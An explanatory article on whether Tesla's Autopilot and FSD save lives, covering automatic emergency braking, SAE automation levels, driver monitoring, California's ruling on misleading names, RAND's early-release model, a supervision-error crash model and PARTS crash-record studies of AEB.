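# Tesla Autopilot, active safety features and whether imperfect partial automation saves lives

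## What Tesla's driver assistance does and who is driving

Tesla's cars have two kinds of driver assistance. Active safety features warn the driver, or briefly brake or steer, when a crash looks likely; otherwise, the person does all the driving. Partial automation, which Tesla has sold mainly as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, steers and controls speed continuously, sometimes for hours, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

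Tesla and its supporters hold that Tesla's driver assistance systems already save lives, despite their mistakes. Critics reply that most of the benefit comes from the active safety features, and that partial automation tempts drivers to stop watching the road. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same car usually has both.

### An emergency stop, step by step

Suppose a driver travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres a second) glances at a phone just as the traffic ahead stops. Carmakers developed automatic emergency braking (AEB) for this situation. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, describes how the car responds.

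The car's cameras, plus other sensors on some cars, cover up to about 160 metres of the path ahead, or eight seconds of driving at 20 metres a second. Software looks for vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians and estimates how far away they are. Engineers usually express the danger as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a stationary car is 60 metres ahead, the time to collision is three seconds. If that car were moving away at 15 metres a second, it would be twelve seconds. Tesla does not state in the manual how many seconds trigger a response, but the driver can set the warning to come early, medium or late, or switch it off until the next drive.

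The car first warns the driver by sounding a chime and showing the vehicle ahead in red on the touchscreen. It does not slow down at this stage, and the alert stops if the driver brakes or the obstacle moves away. If the driver does nothing and the software classes a collision as imminent, AEB applies the brakes. The brake pedal drops abruptly and the brake lights come on.

A few metres' difference in where braking starts can determine whether AEB prevents a collision or only makes it less severe. If a car brakes hard on dry asphalt, losing 8 metres per second of speed every second, it needs 25 metres to stop from 72 km/h. If braking starts 25 metres from an obstacle, the car stops just short of it. If braking starts 15 metres away, the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h, with 40% of its original kinetic energy. Tesla cautiously warns owners that AEB serves to reduce the severity of an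 impact and is "not designed to avoid a collision". In practice it can do either, and crash records show how often each happens.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works only between roughly 5 and 200 km/h. The driver can override it by turning the wheel sharply, by accelerating hard, or by pressing and releasing the brake pedal. Braking also stops when the software no longer detects the obstacle. An owner can disable AEB from the touchscreen with the car in Park, but it comes back on at the next start. It sometimes fails to brake for an obstacle, or brakes when it shouldn't. Tesla says difficult cases include debris on the road, vehicles only partly in the lane, sharp curves, heavy rain, glare and dirty cameras.

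### The rest of the active safety features

Tesla has fitted active safety features as standard to every car built since September 2014, according to Tesla's *Autopilot*, a support page for American owners. They work without a subscription, as InsideEVs' *'The Car Stopped Itself'* points out. Besides AEB and the forward collision warning just described, they include:

- Side Collision Warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle alongside the car.
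- Blind Spot Monitoring, which warns of a vehicle or obstacle during a lane change.
- Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, which cuts motor power at low speed when something stands in the way, for instance when a driver parked in front of a closed garage door stamps on the accelerator.
- Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane. The general term is lane keeping assistance.
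- Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which does the same when leaving the lane could cause a collision.
- A drowsiness warning, which uses the cabin camera to look for signs of fatigue.

The last item comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of safety evidence that the company assembled to win European approval for Full Self-Driving.

### Cruise control, Autopilot and FSD

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car in front. Tesla calls its version Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Lane centering tracks the lane markings and continually makes small steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Tesla calls this Autosteer. It always runs together with the cruise control, and the two make up Autopilot. Autopilot works up to 85 mph, and Tesla tells British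 owners to use it on motorways with a central divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic.

Lane keeping assistance acts only when the car drifts, whereas Autosteer, a lane centering system, steers for the driver whenever it is on. SAE International's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) says lane keeping assistance is meant to address crashes that follow from inadvertently leaving the lane or road, and classes it as no automation. The press confuses the two systems. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, for example, describes Autosteer as "lane keeping".

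FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, goes much further. It changes lanes, takes exits, stops at traffic lights, turns at intersections and handles roundabouts, on city streets as well as highways. Eight cameras feed a neural network, a program Tesla trained to imitate good human driving instead of following hand-written rules. The driver starts FSD with a button on the touchscreen and ends it by braking or taking over the steering. Tesla promises in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the car can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and tells owners in the same passage that the feature does not replace them as the driver.

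### Level 2 and the role of the driver

SAE International, an engineering society that writes many car industry standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, at Level 2 it handles both, and from Level 3 upwards it performs the whole driving task while engaged. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2, so the driver is responsible for everything besides steering and speed, including watching for hazards, deciding whether the system is suitable for the road, and taking over at once when it goes wrong, whether or not it gives a warning.

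It is tempting to read the levels as grades, with Level 3 better than Level 2. SAE rejects that reading. In SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the current standard, the society explains that no test can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns it, according to how it intends to divide the work between person and machine. A prototype built for Level 4, meaning no human backup within its operating area, stays at Level 4 even with a test driver aboard to catch its mistakes. By the same logic FSD can thread its way through a city centre and still be Level 2, a point Tesla itself makes in its European dossier. Nor does a driver lose the role by neglecting it. SAE's own chart, which appears in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), tells drivers: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". (Who pays after a crash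 is a separate question, which courts answer by their own rules.)

Because Autopilot and FSD are Level 2 systems, any crash rate for them reflects both the system and the driver. Tesla accepts this, and lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates it reports. A low rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers catch most of them, and the rate alone can't show which. The Level 2 label doesn't help, because it doesn't indicate how often a system makes mistakes.

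AEB and lane keeping assistance do not rank above zero on this scale. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the current standard from SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, excludes them because they only provide "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations" and so do not change what the driver has to do.

Evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes does not show that Autopilot does, because the two affect the driver's role differently. When AEB fails to brake, the driver is roughly where they would have been without it, already in control of the car and ideally watching the road. AEB can brake when nothing is there, and some drivers may come to rely on it, but it mostly adds to ordinary driving. Partial automation replaces ordinary driving with supervision. When lane centering fails,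 a driver who may not have steered for ten minutes has to notice the failure before correcting it. Whether partial automation makes driving safer depends on how often the system errs and how reliably drivers catch its errors, and they may catch them less reliably as the system improves.

The effects of Autopilot and AEB are also hard to separate in the data. The two systems share cameras, computer and software, and a Tesla has AEB whether or not Autopilot is on. Comparing a new Tesla on Autopilot with an old car that has neither system therefore counts AEB's effect as part of Autopilot's.

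### How the car checks on the driver

Because Level 2 depends on a watchful person, Tesla monitors the driver. When Autosteer is on, a sensor measures the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If the force is too low, the car gives increasingly urgent visible and audible alerts, and a driver who repeatedly ignores them cannot use Autopilot for the rest of that trip. A camera above the rear-view mirror also checks where the driver is looking.

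The steering sensor registers a hand resting on the wheel even if the driver is reading messages, while the camera can detect averted eyes but not whether the driver is thinking about the traffic. For FSD (Supervised), Tesla has been relying more on the camera and less on the steering sensor. In the European dossier, it asked to drop the hands-on-wheel reminders whenever the camera can see the driver. If the driver is inattentive for too long, the car issues a "Take Over Immediately" alert, and if the driver still does not respond, it slows to a complete stop. The studies of driver behaviour address whether these measures keep people attentive.

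### Names and versions since 2015

Tesla released Autosteer in a software update in October 2015. The brand names are older than many of the features they describe. Tesla had used "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, as it argued in the California case recounted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026). The current FSD feature dates from 2020, according to the same article.

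In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras, a design it calls Tesla Vision. CarsGuide's *For your safety we strongly advise against it* quotes Tesla as saying that camera-only cars kept or improved their safety ratings and brake better for pedestrians. The change affects how to read older evidence, because a study of Teslas from 2018 evaluates automatic emergency braking that used radar.

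The names brought Tesla into conflict with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). From May 2021 Tesla's website described a system meant for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though no Tesla on sale could do that. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla afterwards replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that the department adopted this finding on 16 December 2025. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV did not suspend the manufacturing licence, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before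 the dealer suspension took effect. The ruling concerned advertising, not whether the systems cause or prevent crashes.

Tesla complied, and the California DMV closed the matter on 17 February (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). By then Tesla had done more than change its wording. On 22 January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer as standard equipment on new cars in the United States and Canada, according to CBT News' *Tesla restructures Autopilot features*. Autosteer had been standard on every Tesla for nearly seven years, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). The active safety features stayed on every car, as Tesla Oracle's *Tesla replaces standard Autopilot with TACC, Musk explains why* (2026) confirmed from Tesla's order page. Autosteer is not one of them, although Electrek's headline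 calls it a "basic safety feature". On 14 February, the day the DMV's 60-day deadline expired, Tesla also stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000 and made it subscription-only. Electrek does not regard the timing as a coincidence.

A new Tesla in the United States now comes with the active safety features and adaptive cruise control, and FSD (Supervised) costs $99 a month. Germany's transport ministry objected that the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads buyers, and *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. British buyers still get Autopilot as standard, including Autosteer. They can add "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic", which despite the similar name does not yet steer on city streets. Customers cannot buy a Tesla anywhere that needs no supervision. *Tesla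 skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company has promised one for next year.

### Reading a crash rate

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from comparing crash rates. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving done, usually in miles. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives a rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0.5 means the first group's rate is half the second's.

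But the groups being compared may differ in ways other than the system under study. For example, in Tesla's own figures for North America in 2025, 63% of the miles on FSD (Supervised) were highway miles, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads because they have no intersections or oncoming traffic.

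Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and every car has 1 crash per 10 million miles on highways and 4 per 10 million on other roads, whether or not FSD is on. Over a billion miles, the FSD group drives 630 million miles on highways and 370 million elsewhere, and has 63 + 148 = 211 crashes. Over the same distance, the manual group drives 460 million and 540 million, and has 46 + 216 = 262. The rate ratio is 211/262, or about 0.81, so FSD appears to prevent about a fifth of crashes only because more of its miles are on highways.

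Statisticians call this confounding. We can remove it here by comparing highway miles only with highway miles, which brings the ratio back to 1. In the European dossier, Tesla splits its figures by type of road but acknowledges that it cannot adjust its fleet-wide data for weather, time of day or heavy traffic. Confounding could also make a useful system look worthless if drivers tended to switch it on in dense traffic and drive themselves on empty roads.

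## The argument for releasing automation before it is perfect

After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016, some critics wanted Tesla to disable the system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, refused that July in his plan for the company, *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016). He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would "therefore be morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or legal liability.

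The argument for early release is that a flawed system will kill some people, but if it prevents more deaths than it causes, more people will die if it is held back. The system should therefore be judged against driving without it rather than against perfection. In 2016, that meant comparing it with ordinary drivers in the United States, where there was one death for every 89 million miles, according to the figure Musk quoted.

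Musk was more careful here than he and Tesla have often been since. He condemned delaying release because of concerns about publicity or liability, which is different from delaying it to find out whether the system works. He also kept the "beta" label on Autopilot, partly to make drivers less complacent, so Tesla knew early on that people might trust the system too much. He promised to drop the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

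### How the claim grew

In March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018) reprinted Tesla's statement, in which the company wrote, "No one knows about the accidents that didn't happen". This is a fair point, since avoided crashes usually leave no record and have no victims to name. Tesla also estimated that about 900,000 lives a year would be saved if cars worldwide were as safe as its own.

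That number appears to be based on Tesla's statement that someone driving a Tesla with Autopilot hardware was 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. If every vehicle achieved that, deaths would fall by 1 − 1/3.7, or 73%, and 73% of the world's 1.25 million road deaths is about 910,000. But the 3.7 describes cars that have the hardware, whether or not Autopilot is on, and the same hardware runs automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the estimate does not measure what Autopilot adds. It also assumes that one carmaker's record would hold for every vehicle in the world, including lorries, motorcycles and old cars.

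In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article about Autopilot crashes, Tesla called it "morally indefensible" not to offer its systems to more people and said Autopilot was about ten times safer than the American average. In April 2026 Musk wrote on X that even if Tesla saved 90% of the million people who die on the roads each year, it would "still get sued for the 10% who did die". Tesla has never released data that support a tenfold improvement, according to Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026). Musk has also warned that delay in approving FSD (Supervised) in Europe "will cost lives", as International Business Times UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026) reported in October.

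Tesla makes a more measured case in its European dossier. It argues that a driver with FSD is safer than one without it, and that this doesn't require "flawless performance" because the driver can take over when the software makes a mistake. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the tenfold figure and would hold even if the system cut deaths by only a tenth.

### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

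RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, also used a 10% threshold when it estimated the lives at stake. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared a policy that lets companies sell self-driving cars once they are that much safer than the average human driver with stricter policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

The researchers modeled 500 possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the permissive policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions over 15 years, and under all of them over 30 years. At best, waiting made little difference to the death toll, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

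RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures for the United States. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020. Buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles driven, but by 2035 they are about 90% safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. The public accepts them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about half as many.

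Rough arithmetic explains the difference. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that annual toll, self-driving cars that cover 5% of all miles and are 10% safer would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 lives a year. If they cover 80% and are 90% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 26,640. Nearly all the benefit arrives decades after launch, so early release saves lives mainly by bringing those later gains forward, and the 10% advantage at the start hardly matters. In testimony to Congress titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) said some policymakers might even choose to allow cars that drive worse than the average person, if early use made them improve quickly.

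So the result depends heavily on the assumption that early sales speed up adoption and learning. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict either. It calculates deaths from figures the user supplies for the growth in traffic, how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress (2017).

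Nor did Kalra and Groves recommend release at 10% without reservation. A crash in even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that halted the industry, and Kalra thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

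The bigger difficulty in applying RAND's model to Tesla is that it covers vehicles without a supervising driver. Much of the hope for such vehicles comes from removing the driver's failings. Alcohol plays a part in 29% of fatal crashes in America, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%, according to figures Kalra gave Congress. The person supervising Autopilot can still be drunk, distracted or tired. RAND's model also uses a single number for a car's safety, which improves as the software does. With a Level 2 system, safety depends on the software and the driver together, and one can get worse while the other gets better.

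Carried over to Autopilot or FSD (Supervised), the case for early release needs four premises:

1. The same driver crashes less with the system than without it.
2. Use on public roads improves the system faster than testing would.
3. No safer alternative is available in the meantime.
4. The risk falls fairly on the people who bear it.

### The same driver, with and without the system

When Musk called Autopilot significantly safer in 2016, he had very little evidence. Autopilot had not yet covered 178 million miles, the distance over which American drivers have two deaths on average. At that average rate, chance would still produce one death or none about 41% of the time, so a single death could not distinguish a safer system from an ordinary one. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which a car would have to drive 482 million kilometres, or 300 million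 miles, without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver.

Tesla no longer lacks mileage data. According to the European dossier, owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles on FSD (Supervised). But the results may still be confounded, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla now compares FSD with manual driving in its own cars on the same class of road, with active safety features on. This is much better than a comparison with the average American car, but even Tesla calls the results "observational associations".

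Musk's phrase "when used correctly" raises a separate objection. Tesla set the same condition in 2024, and attributed the crashes in the Washington Post's article to "significant driver misuse". But a regulator deciding on a release needs the crash rate for everyone who will use the system, including careless drivers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that blaming them will not prevent the next crash. He mentions people who appear to buy advanced Level 2 cars so that they can ride home drunk. Tesla's defenders could reply that drunk people drive home in ordinary cars too, and that the software might well drive better than they would. That is possible, but whether the system makes these trips safer overall depends on how many of those people would otherwise have taken a taxi.

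### A better system and a worse supervisor

Simple arithmetic makes the driver's part clearer. Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors the system makes per million miles, meaning errors that would end in a major collision if nobody stepped in. Let *m* be the share of those errors that the driver fails to catch. Then:

crash rate = *e* × *m*

Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. If manual driving leads to 0.51 major collisions per million miles, the rate from Tesla's own collision counts, the supervised system is safer only if *e* × *m* is below 0.51.

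Suppose *e* is 20, or one dangerous error every 50,000 miles. Then *m* must be below 0.51/20, or 2.55%, so the driver has to catch over 97% of the errors. If engineers reduce *e* to 2, *m* can be as high as 25.5%, and catching about 75% is enough. If *e* is below 0.51, the car would be safer than manual driving even if the driver caught none of the errors. These values of *e* are illustrative. Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers have to take over, so outsiders can't calculate the real value.

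A better system leaves less for the driver to catch, which favours the optimists, but people also watch it less closely. Koopman imagines a car advertised as stopping at stop signs. Drivers will be ready to brake at every sign if the car stops at only half of them, but hardly any will be ready at the thousandth sign if it has stopped at the previous 999.

Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year on the system would encounter a dangerous error about once every four years if *e* is 20, and about once every 40 years if *e* is 2. Smaller mistakes, such as a late brake or a hesitant turn, may keep the driver alert between dangerous errors, but they also become rarer as the system improves.

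The table below follows an imaginary system as it improves. All the values of *e* and *m* are made up.

| Dangerous errors per million miles (*e*) | Share the driver misses (*m*) | Major collisions per million miles | Compared with manual driving (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 61% lower |
| 5 | 8% | 0.40 | 22% lower |
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 18% higher |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 41% lower |

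When *e* falls from 20 to 2, the software becomes ten times better, but the crash rate triples because *m* grows thirtyfold. Risk rises whenever *m* grows by a larger factor than *e* shrinks. This increase is limited because a driver can miss at most all of the errors. Once the software alone is safer than a human driver, lapses in supervision can no longer make the car more dangerous than manual driving.

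In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that rapid progress would soon make driver vigilance a moot point. He compared the supervising driver to a lift operator, whom nobody wants now that automatic lifts are safer. He expected human intervention to make the car less safe by the following year, and said he would be shocked if it did not. Seven years later, Tesla still requires the driver to supervise. The lift comparison helps Tesla's case only if Tesla moves through the middle rows of the table quickly, or if drivers stay more alert than assumed in the table, which experiments and road studies would have to show.

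The model leaves out crashes that the driver's own interventions cause, such as when a correct manoeuvre startles someone into grabbing the wheel and swerving into the next lane. It also leaves out crashes that neither the driver nor the system could have avoided, such as when another car runs into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light. The manual rate of 0.51 includes these unavoidable crashes, so the comparison favours the system. If they came to 0.2 per million miles, *e* × *m* would have to stay below 0.31, and at an *e* of 2 the driver would need to catch about 85% of errors instead of 75%. AEB would lower that share, because it may still stop the car after both the software and the driver have missed something, but it uses the same cameras as Autopilot and may miss the same obstacle.

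*m* also varies greatly between kinds of error, which an average value does not show. Koopman separates limitations, which a driver can see coming, from misbehaviour such as a sudden swerve. A driver who knows that the car ignores traffic lights will handle the lights, but even the most attentive driver cannot reliably correct a violent swerve in a fraction of a second. If most of the errors that remain in a mature system are sudden, *m* will be high even with an excellent supervisor.

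### Learning on the road

Part of the argument for early release is that people accept some risk now so that the software improves. Software that learns from examples needs many examples of dangerous situations, which are rare. Kalra told Congress that test fleets would need decades, sometimes centuries, to drive enough miles to prove a self-driving car safe. Customers accumulate miles much faster. They drove nearly 2 billion miles on FSD (Supervised) in 2025, while Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe has driven about 793,000.

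In the 2019 interview, Musk said that when a driver takes over from Autopilot, the car reports it, and Tesla tries to establish whether the driver stepped in for convenience or because the system was going wrong. His rule of thumb was that "all input is error". He also said that when a car crosses an intersection without the driver intervening, Tesla uses that crossing as an example of how to do it.

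Tesla can collect much of the useful data, though, without customers handing over the steering. The car has its cameras whoever is driving, and Tesla trains FSD to imitate good human drivers, who can supply examples by driving normally. A company can also run new software silently in the background and compare its choices with the driver's. But that software doesn't control the car, so engineers can't see where its choices would have led. If it would have drifted towards the kerb, the human keeps the car in its lane, and they never see what would have happened next. A takeover shows them where the system fails when it is driving. Customers who use FSD therefore supply data that manual driving can't, but probably less than the billions of miles suggest.

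The robotaxi company Waymo is a difficult case for Kalra and Groves's premise that self-driving cars are unlikely to improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo tested its cars with safety drivers rather than asking private car owners to supervise its software, and it now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Electrek points out that Waymo also publishes peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers on the same roads. Tesla's supporters can reply that Waymo serves a limited number of cities, while a Tesla has to cope with roads almost anywhere. That makes customers' miles more valuable to Tesla, but it also means that customers encounter more situations in which nobody has tested the car.

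Musk estimated in 2016 that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles before they approved true self-driving. Tesla's fleet was then adding just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching 6 billion at that pace would have taken about five and a half years. Owners have now driven more than 6 billion miles on FSD alone, and a driver still has to supervise the car. Tesla reports that FSD's collision rates off the highway have improved from year to year, but the rates can't show how much of the improvement came from customers' driving and how much from larger neural networks or faster computers.

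### What else could save lives in the meantime

Drivers who have to wait for partial automation can still have active safety features. When RAND's report came out, Carolyn Said (2017) noted in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that automatic braking and lane sensors were already making human-driven cars safer and would probably keep improving. Tesla itself now sells new cars in the US with active safety features but without Autosteer. Autopilot should therefore be judged by how many more lives it saves than those features do alone.

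Delaying self-driving cars also loses fewer lives if ordinary cars become safer. In the rough arithmetic above, self-driving cars that were 90% safer than today's drivers and covered 80% of miles saved 26,640 lives a year. If active safety features cut the death rate in ordinary cars by 30%, the self-driving cars would save 37,000 × 0.80 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 17,760 lives a year, a third fewer.

Tesla argues that continuous steering and speed control also improve safety. "The more automation technology offered to support the driver, the safer the driver", the company wrote in 2024. One plausible reason is that AEB acts in the last seconds before an impact, whereas FSD can slow down well before a bend or stop for a red light that the driver hasn't noticed. But a car that steers and brakes all the time can also make mistakes at any time, so the net benefit is the crashes it prevents minus the crashes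 it causes.

A carmaker could also reverse the roles, using the same software to watch the road while the person drives and to step in when it detects danger. Unlike a person who has to watch a machine, the computer wouldn't get bored. The driver would stay in practice and, as with AEB, would usually be no worse off if the software failed. But the driver would still have to do the work of driving, and relief from that work is a large part of what Tesla's customers pay for.

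Regulators could limit partial automation rather than withhold it. Kalra suggested pilot projects in constrained environments, and a two-stage scheme in which a company first sells a small number of vehicles and then, once they have proved safe, many more. Koopman would prevent the system from engaging on roads or in weather outside its design limits. He thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. Every such limit reduces the miles from which the system learns, which is a serious drawback for anyone who believes strongly in learning from customers' driving.

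### Who bears the risk

A Tesla notifies its driver of the duty to supervise, and the driver "consents", as Tesla put it in 2024, but cyclists and people in oncoming cars have not. Electrek objects that Musk treats the families who sue Tesla as "collateral damage in a utilitarian trade they never agreed to".

Cyclists are exposed to human drivers without their consent, just as they are to automated cars. Kalra compared early self-driving cars to teenagers, who endanger others while they learn. Society still lets teenagers drive, subject to a minimum age and restricted permits. If the system does save lives, delaying it also harms people who never agreed to the delay, though no one can identify them even afterwards. A rule that everyone on the road must consent would therefore forbid both releasing the system and delaying it.

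A stronger complaint concerns the crashes that the system causes. Suppose it prevents ten deaths and causes three. Seven fewer people die, but the three who died might have got home safely in an ordinary car. As Electrek points out, Musk's remark about the 10% who die blurs the difference between people the system failed to save and people whose deaths it caused. Many of the lawsuits allege that Autopilot or FSD did something wrong, such as steering into a barrier. Tesla may have been right to release the system and still owe compensation to the families of people killed in crashes it caused. If the benefits are as large as Musk believes, Tesla should be able to release the system and pay for the harm.

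Tesla has resisted that conclusion. After Huang's death, the company denied responsibility, arguing that he knew Autopilot was imperfect. *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes its statement: "The fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise." Even if this reasoning holds for drivers, it applies poorly to pedestrians, because Tesla promised them nothing and they had no chance to read its warnings.

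The risk may also shift from one group to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* recounts the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths could still be unethical if one group's safety came at another's expense. If a new system cut annual deaths among car occupants from 80 to 50 but raised deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall by 20, but cyclist deaths would rise by half, and the cyclists would get none of the convenience. Tesla maintained in 2018 that Autopilot makes the world safer for pedestrians and cyclists as well as occupants. If that is true, Lin's objection doesn't apply, but a count of airbag deployments can't establish it, because a car can hit a cyclist without setting off an airbag.

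Society normally settles such questions through public rules instead of individual consent, and Europe is about to do so for FSD. Member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. ETSC disputes that this amounts to public agreement. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) describes the body that will decide as "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors".

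## Automatic emergency braking in crash records

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the obvious alternative for drivers who would have to wait for partial automation. Researchers can estimate its effect fairly well because Americans bought millions of cars with it and millions without it during the same years.

### Matching cars to police reports

A police crash report includes the car's identification number, which the manufacturer can use to tell whether the car left the factory with AEB. In 2018 a group of carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, set up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) to combine crash reports with manufacturers' equipment records. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US government pays for the work, and MITRE, a non-profit research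 organisation, stores and analyses the data. The members decide by consensus what to study, so in principle a carmaker could block a question it disliked.

Police reports don't show how far each car drives, so they can't give a crash rate directly. PARTS instead uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares one kind of crash with another. AEB should make a car less likely to run into the back of another car, but it should hardly affect how often other cars run into the back of it. The number of times cars in a group are hit from behind therefore shows roughly how much that group is out in traffic.

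Suppose cars without AEB are the striking car in 100 crashes and the struck car in 100. Cars with AEB are also the striking car in 100 crashes, but the struck car in 200. Going by the striking crashes alone, AEB has achieved nothing. But other drivers ran into the second group twice as often, which suggests that it covers about twice the distance in similar traffic. Dividing striking by struck crashes in each group, and then one result by the other, gives:

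(100 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 100) = 0.5

AEB has halved the crashes it is meant to prevent. This estimate is an odds ratio, but it can be read like a rate ratio as long as AEB does not change how often equipped cars are struck.

### What PARTS found

In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), published that January, the partnership applied this method to 98 million cars of 168 models. Police in 16 states had reported 21.2 million crashes between 2016 and 2023, and MITRE matched 7.7 million of the vehicles in them to the manufacturers' records. The counts for two-vehicle rear-end crashes were:

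| | Striking car | Struck car | Striking ÷ struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.418, a reduction of 58%. PARTS reports 49%, because some of the raw difference has causes other than AEB. It used logistic regression, a statistical model, to compare cars with and without AEB while holding constant other recorded factors, such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. New cars also crash less for reasons unrelated to AEB, and hardly any recent models lack it, so PARTS also subtracted a correction for cars from model year 2020 onwards.

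The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 50%. It is so narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only chance, not errors in the adjustments. Having removed nine percentage points by adjusting for what the police and carmakers record, PARTS can't rule out that something unrecorded would remove more. Careful drivers, for instance, may have been keener to pay for AEB when it was an optional extra. They would run into other cars less often with or without it, and the struck crashes would not reveal this. If that were the main explanation, though, the apparent benefit should have faded as AEB became standard and careless drivers got it too. In fact the reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. (The later figure leans more heavily on the correction for new cars, so the trend is not conclusive.)

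The method also depends on AEB not changing how often cars that have it are struck from behind. If AEB often braked for no reason, more drivers would run into the back of those cars, and these extra crashes would make AEB look more effective than it is.

PARTS tested this with actual mileage in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, some taken at dealer visits and some sent by the cars. Per mile, cars with AEB were struck about as often as cars without it, or less often. NHTSA puts the mileage-based estimate of AEB's benefit at 50%, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. That gap would arise if other drivers ran into cars with AEB about 4% less often, since 0.50 ÷ 0.96 is about 0.52, which corresponds to a 48% reduction. The usual method may therefore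 slightly understate the benefit.

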